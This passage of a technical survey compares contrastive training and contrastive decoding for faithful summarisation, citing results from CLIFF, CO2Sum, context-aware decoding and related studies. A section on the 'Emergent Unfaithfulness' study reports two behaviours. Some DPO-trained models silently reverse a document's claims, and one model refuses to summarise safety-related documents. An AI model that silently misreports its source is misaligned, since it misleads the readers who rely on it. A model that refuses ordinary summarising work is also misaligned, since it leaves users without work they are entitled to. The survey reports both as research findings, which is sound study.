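The logarithm of this score is the reverse-model formula of Li and colleagues, so two research traditions arrived at the same method.

The other speaker needs no extra network. It takes a single wrong source, the distractor, and derives the listener from the base speaker after each word:

L(x | y₁…yₜ) ∝ S₀(y₁…yₜ | x) · pₜ₋₁(x)

S₁(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ∝ L(x | y₁…yₜ)^α · S₀(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

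Here pₜ₋₁(x) is the listener's belief in source x after the previous word, starting at 0.5 for each source, and α sets how much the listener affects the score. Suppose a summary could begin with "The" or "Harwick's". "The" has a probability of 0.50 under both the Harwick report and the distractor, while "Harwick's" has 0.30 under the Harwick report and 0.03 under the distractor. After "The", the listener still gives the Harwick report 0.50. After "Harwick's", it gives 0.30/0.33, or 0.91. With α at 1, "Harwick's" scores 0.91 × 0.30 = 0.27, higher than "The" at 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The listener's probability can't exceed 1, so at this step a word's advantage over a neutral word is at most a factor of two. A garbled string therefore gains much less than it would from pointwise mutual information.

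The restaurant results show that a model can underuse its source and be improved without retraining. Almost all the training texts mention every attribute, yet the base speaker mentioned whether a restaurant was family-friendly in only 50 per cent of cases, counting exact wording. With a distractor that lacked this attribute, the share rose to 57 per cent. Distractors that lacked the type of food raised mentions of it from 88 to 100 per cent, and those that lacked the price range raised mentions of it from 91 to 98 per cent. The base speaker's probabilities must therefore have depended on details that its output left out.

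BLEU on this task rose from 66.52 to 67.76 with the distractor and to 68.60 with the separate listener. An ensemble of two base speakers scored 65.93, so the gain didn't come simply from having a second network. For news summaries, where the distractor was the previous sentence selected from the same article, ROUGE-1 rose from 40.88 to 41.39.

*Mitigating Hallucinations and Off-target Machine Translation with Source-Contrastive and Language-Contrastive Decoding* (2023) makes a similar comparison in translation, using a randomly selected sentence as the distractor. At each step, it subtracts a fraction of a word's probability given the random sentence from its probability given the sentence being translated.

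### Decoding with and without the passage

A large language model can serve as its own baseline if the passage is missing from its input. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, called this context-aware decoding. For a passage c and a question or instruction q, it chooses the next token from

softmax[(1 + α) logit(yₜ | c, q, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − α logit(yₜ | q, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

A logit is the model's raw score for a token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. With the comparison, a token's probability is proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by a power of the ratio of its probability with the passage to its probability without it.

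In one of their examples, a passage lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but the model answers that the country has won two. Suppose the passage lowers the model's probability for "two" from 0.80 to 0.50 and raises its probability for "three" from 0.05 to 0.30. With α at 1, "two" scores 0.50²/0.80 = 0.31 and "three" scores 0.30²/0.05 = 1.80, so "three" is chosen over "two". The passage had moved the probabilities in the right direction but not far enough, and decoding amplified the change. Comparing probabilities with and without the passage during generation can therefore correct some errors in the probabilities as well as in the choice among good texts.

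With the comparison, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent on questions whose passages had been altered to contradict the original answer. In one model family, tested from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gain on such conflicts grew with model size. This is evidence against limited capacity as the main reason models neglect a passage. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they have memorised.

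Amplifying the passage can make answers worse when the passage agrees with the model's memory. In *Two Views, Two Strengths*, Lee, Park and Lim (2026) describe a passage that says the United States won Olympic hockey gold in 1960. The model answered correctly with ordinary sampling, but answered "not provided" with context-aware decoding. A correct answer that the model already considers likely without the passage gains little from the comparison. Pointwise mutual information has this weakness by definition, because it favours information the source adds over information the source only supports.

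Lee and colleagues also note that removing the passage changes the instruction that refers to it. Their method, factorised contrastive decoding, varies the two separately:

score(yₜ) = ℓ(yₜ) + γ_D [ℓ(yₜ) − ℓ_D(yₜ)] + γ_E [ℓ(yₜ) − ℓ_E(yₜ)]

Here ℓ is the log-probability with the full input, ℓ_D is the log-probability when the instruction is reversed to say that the passage should be ignored, and ℓ_E is the log-probability when the passage is replaced with one from another example. Swapping the passage lowered the log-probability of the model's own answers a median of 22 times as much as reversing the instruction did. But the instruction mattered mainly when the passage contradicted the model's memory, so amplifying the instruction's effect does little harm on ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues set γ_D to 1.0 and γ_E to 0.5.

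The table gives average scores for six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on five question-answering benchmarks.

| Decoding method | Passages that contradict memory | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| Contrast with another passage only | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Contrast with the opposite instruction only | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Factorised contrastive decoding | 67.4 | 75.5 |

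Before rounding, the gain over sampling on contradictory passages is 7.2 points. Context-aware decoding gains slightly more there but gets wrong 7.1 per cent of the ordinary answers that sampling gets right, compared with 3.7 per cent for the factorised method. The row for another passage is the most relevant to contrastive training because it uses a randomly chosen wrong source, as many contrastive objectives do. The gain there was 5.8 points, without any training. However, these tests involve short answers, and a summary depends on its source in many more places.

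All these methods cost more each time the model writes:

| Method | What the comparison requires | Computation when writing |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking with a reverse model | The message's probability given each reply | One reverse pass per candidate, after beam search |
| Distractor-based speaker | Predictions from one wrong source | Two passes per token |
| Context-aware decoding | Predictions without the passage | Two passes per token |
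| Factorised contrastive decoding | Predictions with the opposite instruction and with another passage | Three passes per token; 3.1 times the generation time |
| Contrastive training | Nothing further after training | One pass per token |

### Training and decoding in the same study

Few studies include both kinds of comparison, and their results disagree. In *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers*, Andreas and Klein (2016) had people choose which of two cartoon scenes a caption described. Their "reasoning" speaker sampled 100 captions from an ordinary captioner and kept the one with the best score, based mostly on a listener network and slightly on fluency. People chose correctly 81 per cent of the time with its captions, compared with 69 per cent for a captioner trained on a contrastive objective and 64 per cent for the ordinary captioner.

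Andreas and Klein then trained a faster speaker to imitate the reasoning speaker's captions in a single pass. On the development set, it reached 69 per cent, against 83 per cent for the reasoning speaker and 66 per cent for the ordinary captioner. These results seem to clearly favour decoding, though the reasoning speaker also relied on contrastive training, because its listener had learned from mismatched pairs. The imitating speaker used a small network and learned from random pairs of scenes, which are usually easy to tell apart, so its training may have done little to teach it which details matter.

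White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, found that training a speaker with a listener could work as well as or better than using a listener to choose among candidate descriptions. Their speaker described one of three images and learned directly from the probability that a fixed listener network would pick the right image. On a dataset of colour patches, other listener networks identified the target from its descriptions 94 per cent of the time, the best result of any system. The system that chose among five candidates did slightly worse on colours and about as well on simple shapes, and it took much longer to produce each description.

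This study also has an unusually good control, a speaker with the same design that received the same three images but learned by likelihood from human descriptions. Neural listeners identified the target less accurately from its descriptions, and much less accurately when the test contained colours or shapes missing from the training data. The training objective therefore had an effect beyond that of the extra images. But the speaker that learned from the listener also drifted furthest from normal English. Because the listeners in the tests were neural models, White and colleagues could not tell whether people would understand this speaker's more unusual phrases.

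In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) compared likelihood fine-tuning, two decoding methods and preference training for large language models. This SCOPE is unrelated to the method of the same name for misleading hints. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B's summaries of XSum news articles scored 56.3 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source supports the text. Context-aware decoding raised the score to 57.6, a related decoding method based on mutual information left it at 56.3, and preference training raised it to 65.1.

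Duong and colleagues' preference training appears to achieve a gain that decoding can't match, but the two approaches differ in more than timing. The training changes the text while keeping the source fixed. In the rejected texts, about half the tokens come from the original model without access to the source, and the rest come from the fine-tuned model. Training can lower the loss by avoiding unsupported content, but also by avoiding awkward joins between the two models' output or by favouring human writing over generated writing. ROUGE-L also fell from 34.9 to 27.6, so the summaries changed in other ways too. The experiment shows that likelihood fine-tuning left room for improvement, but not that comparing sources would have achieved that improvement.

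### Evidence that would favour training

Decoding can only amplify differences already present in the model's probabilities. If "3 March" is equally probable given the Harwick report and given a copy without the date, the log-ratio is zero, and weighting it more heavily has no effect. Training could create the missing difference. The clearest evidence would be that contrastive training makes a model better at identifying the right source among very similar ones, when tested on new sources and on texts written by neither the original model nor the contrastively trained one.

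A fair test of the output would further train two copies of one likelihood-trained model on the same data for the same time, one with likelihood alone and one with the comparison added. The likelihood-only copy would then generate text with the best available method for comparing sources during decoding, using the same kind of wrong source as the contrastive training. If the contrastive copy still produced better text in a single pass, training would have added more than a different way of choosing the output. If its lead shrank as the dataset grew, that would suggest the lead came from limited data.

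None of these studies ran that test, and two earlier results suggest that its outcome can't be assumed. Cho and colleagues' gains in question generation and Duan and colleagues' gains in headline generation almost vanished without the comparison during decoding. TAG's ablation removed its matching networks but did not add a comparison during decoding to the likelihood-trained generator.

### Better data and plain fine-tuning

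Plain fine-tuning can provide much of the gain that decoding comparisons bring to models without task-specific training. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on many tasks with instructions, answered 73.0 per cent of the altered-passage questions correctly with ordinary decoding. Context-aware decoding added 4.1 points. LLaMA-30B answered only 37.7 per cent correctly even with context-aware decoding. The models differ in design, and FLAN-T5's training included the original versions of these questions, so part of its advantage comes from familiarity.

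The choice of fine-tuning data also matters. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of controlling how 11 language models use a passage, including fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and empty contexts. With this fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the 32-billion-parameter version without any of these techniques on Natural Questions, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages. No technique was best for every kind of context. Fine-tuning required a lot of computation up front but little in use, whereas the contrastive decoding methods added a moderate amount to every answer. The study of misleading hints is further evidence that the data matters, since likelihood training on a balanced set of contexts reduced the rate of misled answers almost as much as preference training did.

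In Dai and Lin's ablation, about five-sixths of the gain in CIDEr depended on the mismatched pairs, so more training on matched pairs does not explain every result. A different decoding method might have achieved some of the same gain with the original captioner, but Dai and Lin did not include that comparison.

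## Effects on factual consistency

A text that is more specific to its source is not necessarily more accurate. A summary with one wrong number can still be highly specific, and the generic sentence about the council's decision is entirely faithful to the Harwick report.

Suppose one summary of the Harwick report correctly gives the repair cost as £2 million and another gives it as £7 million. The objective compares the Harwick report with a report on school meals, which mentions £2 million for new kitchens. The probabilities are again invented.

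| Summary | Harwick report | School-meals report | Ratio | Harwick report edited to give £7 million | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (£2 million) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.04 | 11 |
| Wrong (£7 million) | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

Given the Harwick report, the correct summary is about 11 times as probable as the wrong one, so it ranks first on likelihood alone. But the wrong summary is 40 times as probable given the Harwick report as it is given the school-meals report, while for the correct summary this ratio is only 9, because £7 million would be an even stranger figure in a summary of the school-meals report. If an objective adds w times the logarithm of this ratio to the log-likelihood, the wrong summary ranks first once w exceeds about 1.6. The school-meals report contains no information about the ferry, so comparing against it can favour either figure by accident.

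The edited report does expose the error, because the wrong summary fits it far better than it fits the original. A copy with the cost deleted would also work, though less clearly. Both figures would be improbable given that copy, and only the correct one would become much more probable given the full report. PFaithBench's contexts with one fact missing are negatives of this kind. The negative can also be a text, here the £7 million summary paired with the correct report.

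An unrelated source can still help with generic errors. Duong and colleagues attribute many hallucinations to patterns from a model's earlier training that interfere with the source. If a summariser adds "after a public consultation" to every council report, the phrase is about as probable under one report as under another, so comparing them does not reward it. The £7 million figure is not an error of this type.

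Most tests that swap the source have used images, where mDPO and context-calibrated DPO reduced the number of invented objects. Readers in the human study of TAG did not rate faithfulness. For text, the direct evidence comes mostly from studies that use negative texts rather than swapped sources.

### Corrupted summaries and the CLIFF method

In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) first studied the errors that summarisers make. They fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS, two pretrained encoder-decoder models, on XSum and on CNN/DailyMail, a news collection whose summaries follow the articles' wording more closely. Two annotators marked the errors in 600 summaries. On XSum, 58.7 per cent of BART's summaries and 44.0 per cent of PEGASUS's contained at least one claim that neither the article nor Wikipedia supported.

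The models tended to be less confident when they began a name or number of this kind. In one football report, BART gave a probability of only 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", an invented opponent. It gave 0.92 to "Wayne", a player's first name that was missing from the article but correct. Cao and Wang used this pattern to collect likely errors from the models' own output, and they also made negatives by editing the references:

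| Type of negative | How it is made | Result for a reference about an emaciated owl found in Flintshire |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Another name of the same type from the article replaces the original | The owl is found in Bettisfield |
| Refilled name | BART fills the gap without the article | The owl is found in a field in South Yorkshire |
| Refilled relation | BART fills two linked gaps without the article | The owl is found dead in London |
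| Regenerated ending | A summariser reads the article and rewrites everything from the name onwards | The owl is found in Nottinghamshire and is now at a wildlife centre |
| Low-confidence output | A summariser's own text contains an improbable name or number | An injured golden owl is found in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

The positives are the reference and a version of it translated into German and back. For every summary, CLIFF averages the decoder's final outputs over all the words and passes the result through a small network to get a vector h. The loss for two positives i and j is

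L_contrast = − log { exp[cos(hᵢ, hⱼ)] / Σₖ exp[cos(hᵢ, hₖ)] }

where cos is the cosine similarity, between −1 and 1, and the sum runs over the other positive and all the negatives. Training adds this loss to the likelihood loss with equal weight.

The formula resembles InfoNCE, but it compares summaries with other summaries. The article affects the comparison only through the decoder, which attends to it while processing each summary. As in TAG, the loss acts on internal vectors and affects the wording only indirectly. Models trained without the small network wrote more nonsensical and repetitive text.

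Cao and Wang compared CLIFF with two alternatives. One generated several summaries and kept the one that FactCC, an entailment classifier, rated highest. The other was unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability p of each token in a negative text through the loss −log(1 − p). They evaluated the results mainly with QuestEval, which asks questions in both directions: it answers questions about the summary from the article and questions about the article from the summary. These are the scores for BART:

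| Training | XSum, QuestEval | XSum, FactCC | XSum, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail, FactCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 33.09 | 23.92 | 37.14 | 50.94 | 49.07 |
| Likelihood, reranked by FactCC | 32.95 | 38.45 | 36.55 | 51.02 | 49.84 |
| Unlikelihood, low-confidence output | 32.01 | 26.30 | 32.04 | 50.82 | 48.66 |
| CLIFF, other summaries in the batch | 33.18 | 24.88 | 36.76 | 50.99 | 52.18 |
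| CLIFF, swapped names | 33.30 | 25.67 | 35.60 | 51.05 | 50.96 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence output | 33.35 | 25.47 | 36.19 | 51.05 | 50.05 |

Using low-confidence output as negatives gave BART small QuestEval gains of 0.26 points on XSum and 0.11 on CNN/DailyMail. PEGASUS gained more, rising from 32.50 to 33.21 on XSum. Low-confidence output was the best or joint best single type of negative on XSum for both models. Negatives that changed a relation often worked better than those that changed only a name. BART scored highest when low-confidence output was combined with swapped names, reaching 33.40 on XSum and 51.32 on CNN/DailyMail.

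When trained with the same negatives, CLIFF scored higher than unlikelihood training on QuestEval in 12 of 14 comparisons for BART and 11 of 14 for PEGASUS. The results therefore depended on the form of the loss as well as on the extra texts.

Three judges also compared each method's summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those of the likelihood-trained BART. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured each method and the percentage that favoured the likelihood-trained model; the rest were ties.

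| Method | XSum, consistency | XSum, informativeness | CNN/DailyMail, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking by FactCC | 23.7 to 4.7 | 3.3 to 12.3 | 4.7 to 0.7 |
| Unlikelihood, refilled names | 26.3 to 11.7 | 6.3 to 13.0 | 17.3 to 3.0 |
| CLIFF, other summaries in the batch | 21.7 to 10.3 | 5.3 to 14.7 | 20.7 to 2.3 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence output | 31.3 to 7.0 | 8.7 to 13.0 | 20.0 to 2.3 |

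On XSum, CLIFF led by 24 points in consistency when its negatives were low-confidence output, but by only 11 when they were summaries of other articles. This fits the argument that unrelated negatives do not cover detailed errors. On CNN/DailyMail, however, both versions led by about 18 points, so unrelated negatives can still help. They may have reduced generic errors, or the loss may have improved the model's representations more generally.

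Every method made the XSum summaries less informative, so some of the improvement probably came from leaving things out. Omission doesn't explain all of it, since the judges found that CLIFF replaced wrong names and numbers with correct ones more often than unlikelihood training or reranking did.

### Were the negatives really wrong?

A later study, *Improving Faithfulness by Augmenting Negative Summaries from Fake Documents* (Wang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2022), cast doubt on both the negatives and the size of the effect. The researchers asked crowd workers whether each article supported the low-confidence summaries that CLIFF uses as negatives. On XSum, the workers judged 60 per cent of these supposedly wrong summaries faithful by majority vote, compared with 64 per cent of the ordinary summaries from a likelihood-trained BART.

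The positives have a similar defect. Most XSum references contain something the article doesn't support, and CLIFF trains the model to prefer them. *FaMeSumm* (2023), a method for medical summaries, first checks each reference against its source and uses those that mention medical terms absent from the source as negatives.

Wang and colleagues tested CLIFF on 100 documents from each of three datasets. The share of faithful summaries rose from 64 to 68 per cent on XSum and from 70 to 73 per cent on Gigaword, but fell from 87 to 83 per cent on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles with few names to correct. Differences of this size could be due to chance. On XSum, each model received 192 individual votes for "supported".

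CoFE makes negatives from a fake source. One model expands a reference summary into a full article, inventing details, and another summarises that article. The result is a fluent summary of a source close to the real one, so these negatives are more like those made by swapping the source than CLIFF's edited summaries are. On XSum, judges rated only 19 per cent of them faithful. CoFE trains by likelihood, without a contrastive loss, on both faithful and unfaithful summaries. Each is labelled with a prefix, and the model uses the "faithful" prefix when generating.

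CoFE's summaries were about as faithful as CLIFF's, at 68 per cent on XSum, 73 on Gigaword and 84 on WikiHow, even though its negatives were better. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two methods' negatives, QuestEval scores on XSum fell from 45.48 to 45.33 for CLIFF and from 45.54 to 45.23 for CoFE. CoFE's cleaner negatives did not improve CLIFF, perhaps because CLIFF's loss is sensitive to the number of negatives and CoFE supplied fewer.

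### Comparing individual words

CLIFF compares whole summaries as vectors. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *CO2Sum*, added a loss on the particular words that are wrong. To make a negative, they first delete short spans from the reference and use a language model to find the words that matter most for predicting the next sentence of the article. They then replace some of these words with similar ones from the article. The decoder loss is

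L_dec = max{ η + average over R of [log p(wrong word) − log p(right word)], 0 }

where R is the set of changed positions and η is a margin. The loss ignores all the words that the two versions share. When it covered the whole summary instead, QAGS, a question-answering measure of consistency, was 71.57 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 73.22 for the changed positions alone. A second loss acts on the encoder, moving the article's vector closer to the reference's and away from the corrupted summary's.

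| Measure | CNN/DailyMail, BART | CNN/DailyMail, CO2Sum | XSum, BART | XSum, CO2Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 70.15 | 73.87 | 13.19 | 13.48 |
| QuestEval | 30.68 | 30.73 | 15.57 | 16.86 |
| Matching facts | 41.94 | 49.72 | 2.71 | 4.34 |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.84 | 43.51 | 43.80 | 40.66 |

"Matching facts" is the percentage of subject-relation-object triples in the summary that also appear in the triples extracted from the article. With CO2Sum, it rose by nearly 8 points on CNN/DailyMail, while QuestEval hardly changed. Copying may explain this, since a fact in the article's own words is more likely to match than a paraphrase. CO2Sum's evaluation included neither human judges nor a measure of copying, so this remains uncertain.

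The ablations show more clearly which corruptions help. Replacing random words raised QAGS only from 70.15 to 70.72, while replacing names raised it to 72.17. Using words chosen by the language model raised it to 72.82, or to 73.22 when new negatives were generated throughout training. The number of changes mattered even more. QAGS was 73.22 with 15 per cent of the words replaced, but 69.79 with 40 per cent, which was worse than with no negatives. A heavily damaged summary is easy to reject, and Liu and colleagues suggest that training against it can disturb what the model has already learned.

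The largest improvement according to human judges comes from a narrow task. At Amazon, Liu, Sun and Gao (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization on Customer Feedback*, summarised complaints about products. About 70 per cent of the inconsistent summaries in their error analysis either named the wrong item or misdescribed the defect. They corrupted references in the same two ways, for instance by turning "product is broken" into "product is not broken", and trained with

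L = L(y) + α max{ L(y) + M − L(y′), 0 }

where L(y) is the likelihood loss for the reference, L(y′) is the same loss for the corrupted version, and M is a margin.

The number of inconsistent summaries fell by 44.1 per cent for BART, tested on 124 cases, and by 31.6 per cent for T5, tested on 600. Only 1.2 per cent of BART's cases and 2.1 per cent of T5's changed from consistent to inconsistent. ROUGE also rose slightly, so the summaries did not become less similar to the human ones. The close match between the artificial errors and the real ones probably explains much of this success. Such a match would be harder to achieve for general news, where errors are more varied.

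### Dialogue: better examples or better contrast?

If a new method supplies both better positive examples and a contrastive loss, either could cause the gain. Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, included the control needed to separate their effects. ChatGPT wrote three good summaries of each dialogue, then altered each one to contain errors. The student models were BART, PEGASUS and Flan-T5, with 406 to 770 million parameters.

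The control used likelihood training on the human reference and ChatGPT's good summaries. Two other versions added a contrastive term to this training. The sequence-level term compares log-probabilities per token and requires the least probable good summary to score higher than the most probable bad one by a margin. The representation-level term is CLIFF's loss. The table averages the published scores over three students and two datasets. AlignScore ranges from 0 to 1. G-Eval, a language model's rating of consistency, ranges from 1 to 5.

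| Training | AlignScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, human references | 0.820 | 4.34 |
| Likelihood, with ChatGPT's summaries added | 0.897 | 4.63 |
| The same, with the sequence-level term | 0.898 | 4.55 |
| The same, with the representation-level term | 0.913 | 4.70 |

About four-fifths of the best method's gain on either measure came from ChatGPT's good summaries alone. The representation-level term added a little. The sequence-level term added nothing on average, mostly because of PEGASUS, whose G-Eval score on one dataset fell from 4.52 to 4.08 when Zhu and colleagues added the term. The same term slightly raised the average for BART and Flan-T5.

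These small differences should be interpreted cautiously, because AlignScore was also used to choose which version of each model to keep, and no people judged the summaries. Summaries in the new style were longer than the human references and shared fewer words with them, which lowered their ROUGE scores. The human references scored only 0.80 and 0.82 on AlignScore for the two datasets, lower than nearly all the student models trained on ChatGPT's summaries.

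Faithfulness is not always the right goal in dialogue. Ishii, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning for Inference in Dialogue*, trained models to infer what speakers leave unstated, such as the motive behind a remark. Their negative examples included plausible but wrong answers that people had checked. Judges found the contrastively trained T5-base's inferences more plausible in 38.7 per cent of comparisons and less plausible in 25.5 per cent, but its AlignScore against the dialogue fell from 0.636 to 0.601. A good inference has to add information, so the lower score may reflect less copying; the correct human answers scored only 0.367.

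The choice of negatives mattered in this task too. BLEU-2 rose from 16.38 to 17.09 when the negatives were the checked wrong answers, but only to 16.40 when they were the model's own output. Ishii and colleagues suspect that training penalised correct answers in the second case because some of the model's output was reasonable.

### Tests on large language models

Duong and colleagues note that earlier successes with contrastive losses on internal vectors involved models of around 500 million parameters, and their own evaluations suggest that the benefit doesn't carry over to larger models. Their alternative, preference training against partly ungrounded text, raised AlignScore, and human judges also found the output more faithful.

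Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, replaced artificial errors with errors made by language models. Four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters summarised news articles and chat conversations, and GPT-4o marked every unsupported span. The largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, made errors in 17 to 30 per cent of its summaries, depending on the dataset. GPT-4o marked on average only 8 to 23 per cent of the tokens in those faulty summaries.

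Huang and colleagues trained the model with a likelihood loss on the summaries without errors and a penalty on the marked spans. They tried three penalties. Gradient ascent reverses the likelihood loss for the wrong tokens, and unlikelihood training uses −log(1 − p). Task vector negation fine-tunes one copy of the model on good summaries and another on bad ones, then adds the first copy's weight changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second copy's.

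| Training, tested on chat conversations | Llama-3.2-1B, G-Eval | Llama-3.1-8B, G-Eval | Llama-3.1-8B, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood on error-free summaries only | 4.035 | 4.581 | 0.900 |
| With gradient ascent | 4.094 | 4.641 | 0.918 |
| With unlikelihood | 4.166 | 4.749 | 0.918 |
| With task vector negation | 4.010 | 4.760 | 0.928 |

The baseline learned from the same good summaries, so the improvement comes from the marked errors. Unlikelihood training was the most stable method and still helped when the errors had a weight of 0.7. Gradient ascent worked only at a weight of about 0.01, and larger weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text. The difference comes from the gradient on a wrong token's raw score, which is p for unlikelihood training and 1 − p for gradient ascent, where p is the token's probability. As the token becomes improbable, unlikelihood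 training stops pushing its score down, while gradient ascent continues at almost full strength.

These results are compatible with CLIFF's advantage over unlikelihood training, because Cao and Wang's version penalised every token of a negative summary, including correct words such as "owl", whereas Huang and colleagues penalised only the errors. Huang and colleagues did not test a contrastive loss, because a token-level one would need a correct counterpart for each wrong token, which their data lacked. They also left DPO for later work. GPT-4o both marked the training errors and produced the G-Eval scores, so the models may partly have learned its particular standards, although AlignScore also rose.

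*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) tries to avoid dependence on a single metric by scoring pairs of summaries with several and keeping only the pairs on which all of them agree. The method needs source documents but no reference summaries or human labels, and it raised smaller models' factuality scores to the level of larger models' scores. Requiring agreement filters out errors specific to one metric, but any bias that all the metrics share remains.

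### When training teaches a model to override its source

Preference training can also make summaries less faithful. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair follow the same template, but one makes a claim that models generally accept and the other makes a conflicting claim. A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. They measured the difference in the percentage of faithful summaries between the two kinds of document.

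Every aligned model had a gap, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. In the Llama-3.1 family, it was 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 26.1 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. When the larger model was asked to reason step by step before summarising, its gap rose to 40.7 points. On safety-related topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to summarise, which a reader can see, whereas the DPO-trained version of Tulu-3 70B reversed the document's claim in 46.9 per cent of its summaries without warning.

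Before DPO, Tulu-3 70B did this in only 6.2 per cent of cases. Its overall gap was 4.2 points before DPO and 31.2 points after. A reversed summary still names the right subject and study, so a retrieval test against unrelated documents would probably count it as a success, but a test against the paired document with the opposite claim would catch the reversal.

Zahraei and colleagues also trained their own 8-billion-parameter models to look for causes. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a gap of 9.7 points, and DPO added 12.1. Removing the safety data lowered the final gap only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although it improved faithfulness on safety topics by 7.5 points. They propose that in the preference pairs, a faithful summary is often labeled as the rejected response when the document contains an objectionable claim.

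They tested this idea by rebuilding the pairs with the faithful summary as the preferred one, then repeating only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The same loss can therefore strengthen or weaken faithfulness, depending on which texts are marked as preferred. Each new pair still contrasted two summaries of one document, and the study did not train a model to tell the paired documents apart.

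The constructed test documents state false claims unusually forcefully, as the findings of large studies. On 328 real posts containing health misinformation, seven models were unfaithful in 37.2 to 45.7 per cent of their direct summaries, mostly because they softened the claims. Only two of the 4,592 responses to these posts silently reversed the claim. An explicit instruction to be faithful improved most models' results on the constructed documents but worsened the results of five of the fifteen. One reason is that the instruction also discouraged separate disclaimers, which had let models report a claim and openly disagree with it.

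### How far the measures can be trusted

Automatic measures of consistency often disagree. When Cao and Wang chose summaries by their FactCC score, that score rose from 23.92 to 38.45 on XSum, but QuestEval fell slightly. Inspection showed that the method sometimes favoured summaries containing peculiar words because FactCC gave those summaries high scores. Cao and Wang also compared the measures with the errors their annotators had marked. On XSum, the correlation with the share of wrong words was −0.43 for QuestEval and −0.02 for FactCC, where −1 would be ideal. Even QuestEval therefore accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in that share between summaries.

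BARTScore, which estimates consistency from the probabilities that a BART model assigns to text, fell in most of Huang and colleagues' experiments while G-Eval and AlignScore rose. The researchers suspect that training to lower the probability of wrong tokens makes BARTScore unsuitable, and they drew no conclusions from it.

A text generator can score higher by copying more of the source without understanding it any better. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) confirms that summaries with more copied text tend to score higher on faithfulness measures. It also tested whether contrastive training could exploit this, using positives that copied heavily and negatives that did not. The improvement was 0.131, almost the same as the average of 0.133 over all ways of choosing the pairs, so choosing them by how much they copied gave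 no advantage.

Copying doesn't seem to explain CLIFF's results on XSum either. In Wang and colleagues' test, the share of copied words there rose only from 76.0 to 76.7 per cent. Copying is a stronger concern for another method they tested, which drops training examples with a high loss. On Gigaword, that method had the highest share of faithful summaries, 76 per cent, but also the longest copied passages, averaging 2.7 words compared with 1.9 for ordinary training.

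A model can also score better by saying less. QuestEval partly guards against this by including questions generated from the article, but an entailment score does not. Human judges notice omissions if they are asked about informativeness, as they were in Cao and Wang's study. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) adds an "ambiguous" label for sentences that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another. When human judges must answer yes or no, such sentences add noise to the results, which matters when two methods differ by only a few points.

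The table lists the main results and, for comparison, two image studies that swapped the source. The last column gives the closest control for the contrastive term or penalty.

| Study | What was swapped | What was measured | Size of the effect | Was the term isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and Wang, CLIFF | Text: edited references or low-confidence output | Human comparison with likelihood training, XSum | More consistent in 31.3% of judgements, less in 7.0% | Partly: unlikelihood training on the same negatives usually did worse on QuestEval |
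| Wang and colleagues, test of CLIFF | Text: low-confidence output | Share of summaries judged faithful | +4, +3 and −4 points on three datasets | Partly: they exchanged negatives between two methods |
| Liu and colleagues, CO2Sum | Text: a few key words | QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | 70.15 to 73.87 | Yes, against likelihood training, but without human judges |
| Liu and colleagues, customer feedback | Text: wrong item or defect | Inconsistent summaries, by human judgement | Down 44.1% (BART) and 31.6% (T5) | Yes, against likelihood training |
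| Zhu and colleagues | Text: summaries altered by ChatGPT | AlignScore, averaged | About 0.02 of a total gain of 0.09 | Yes, against likelihood training on the same good summaries |
| Ishii and colleagues | Text: plausible wrong answers | Human comparison of plausibility | Better in 38.7% of cases, worse in 25.5% | Yes, but plausibility is not faithfulness |
| Duong and colleagues | Text: partly written without the source | AlignScore, XSum | 56.3 to 65.1 | No: the negatives also differed in style |
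| Huang and colleagues | Text: marked errors in models' summaries | G-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B, chat conversations | 4.58 to 4.75 with unlikelihood | Yes, but the penalty is not contrastive |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Text: which summary the pair prefers | Gap in faithfulness between accepted and conflicting claims | 21.6 to 10.7 points | Yes, for the choice of pairs |
| mDPO | Source: a cropped image | Responses with invented objects, Bunny | 40.3% without the source comparison, 27.0% with it | Yes |
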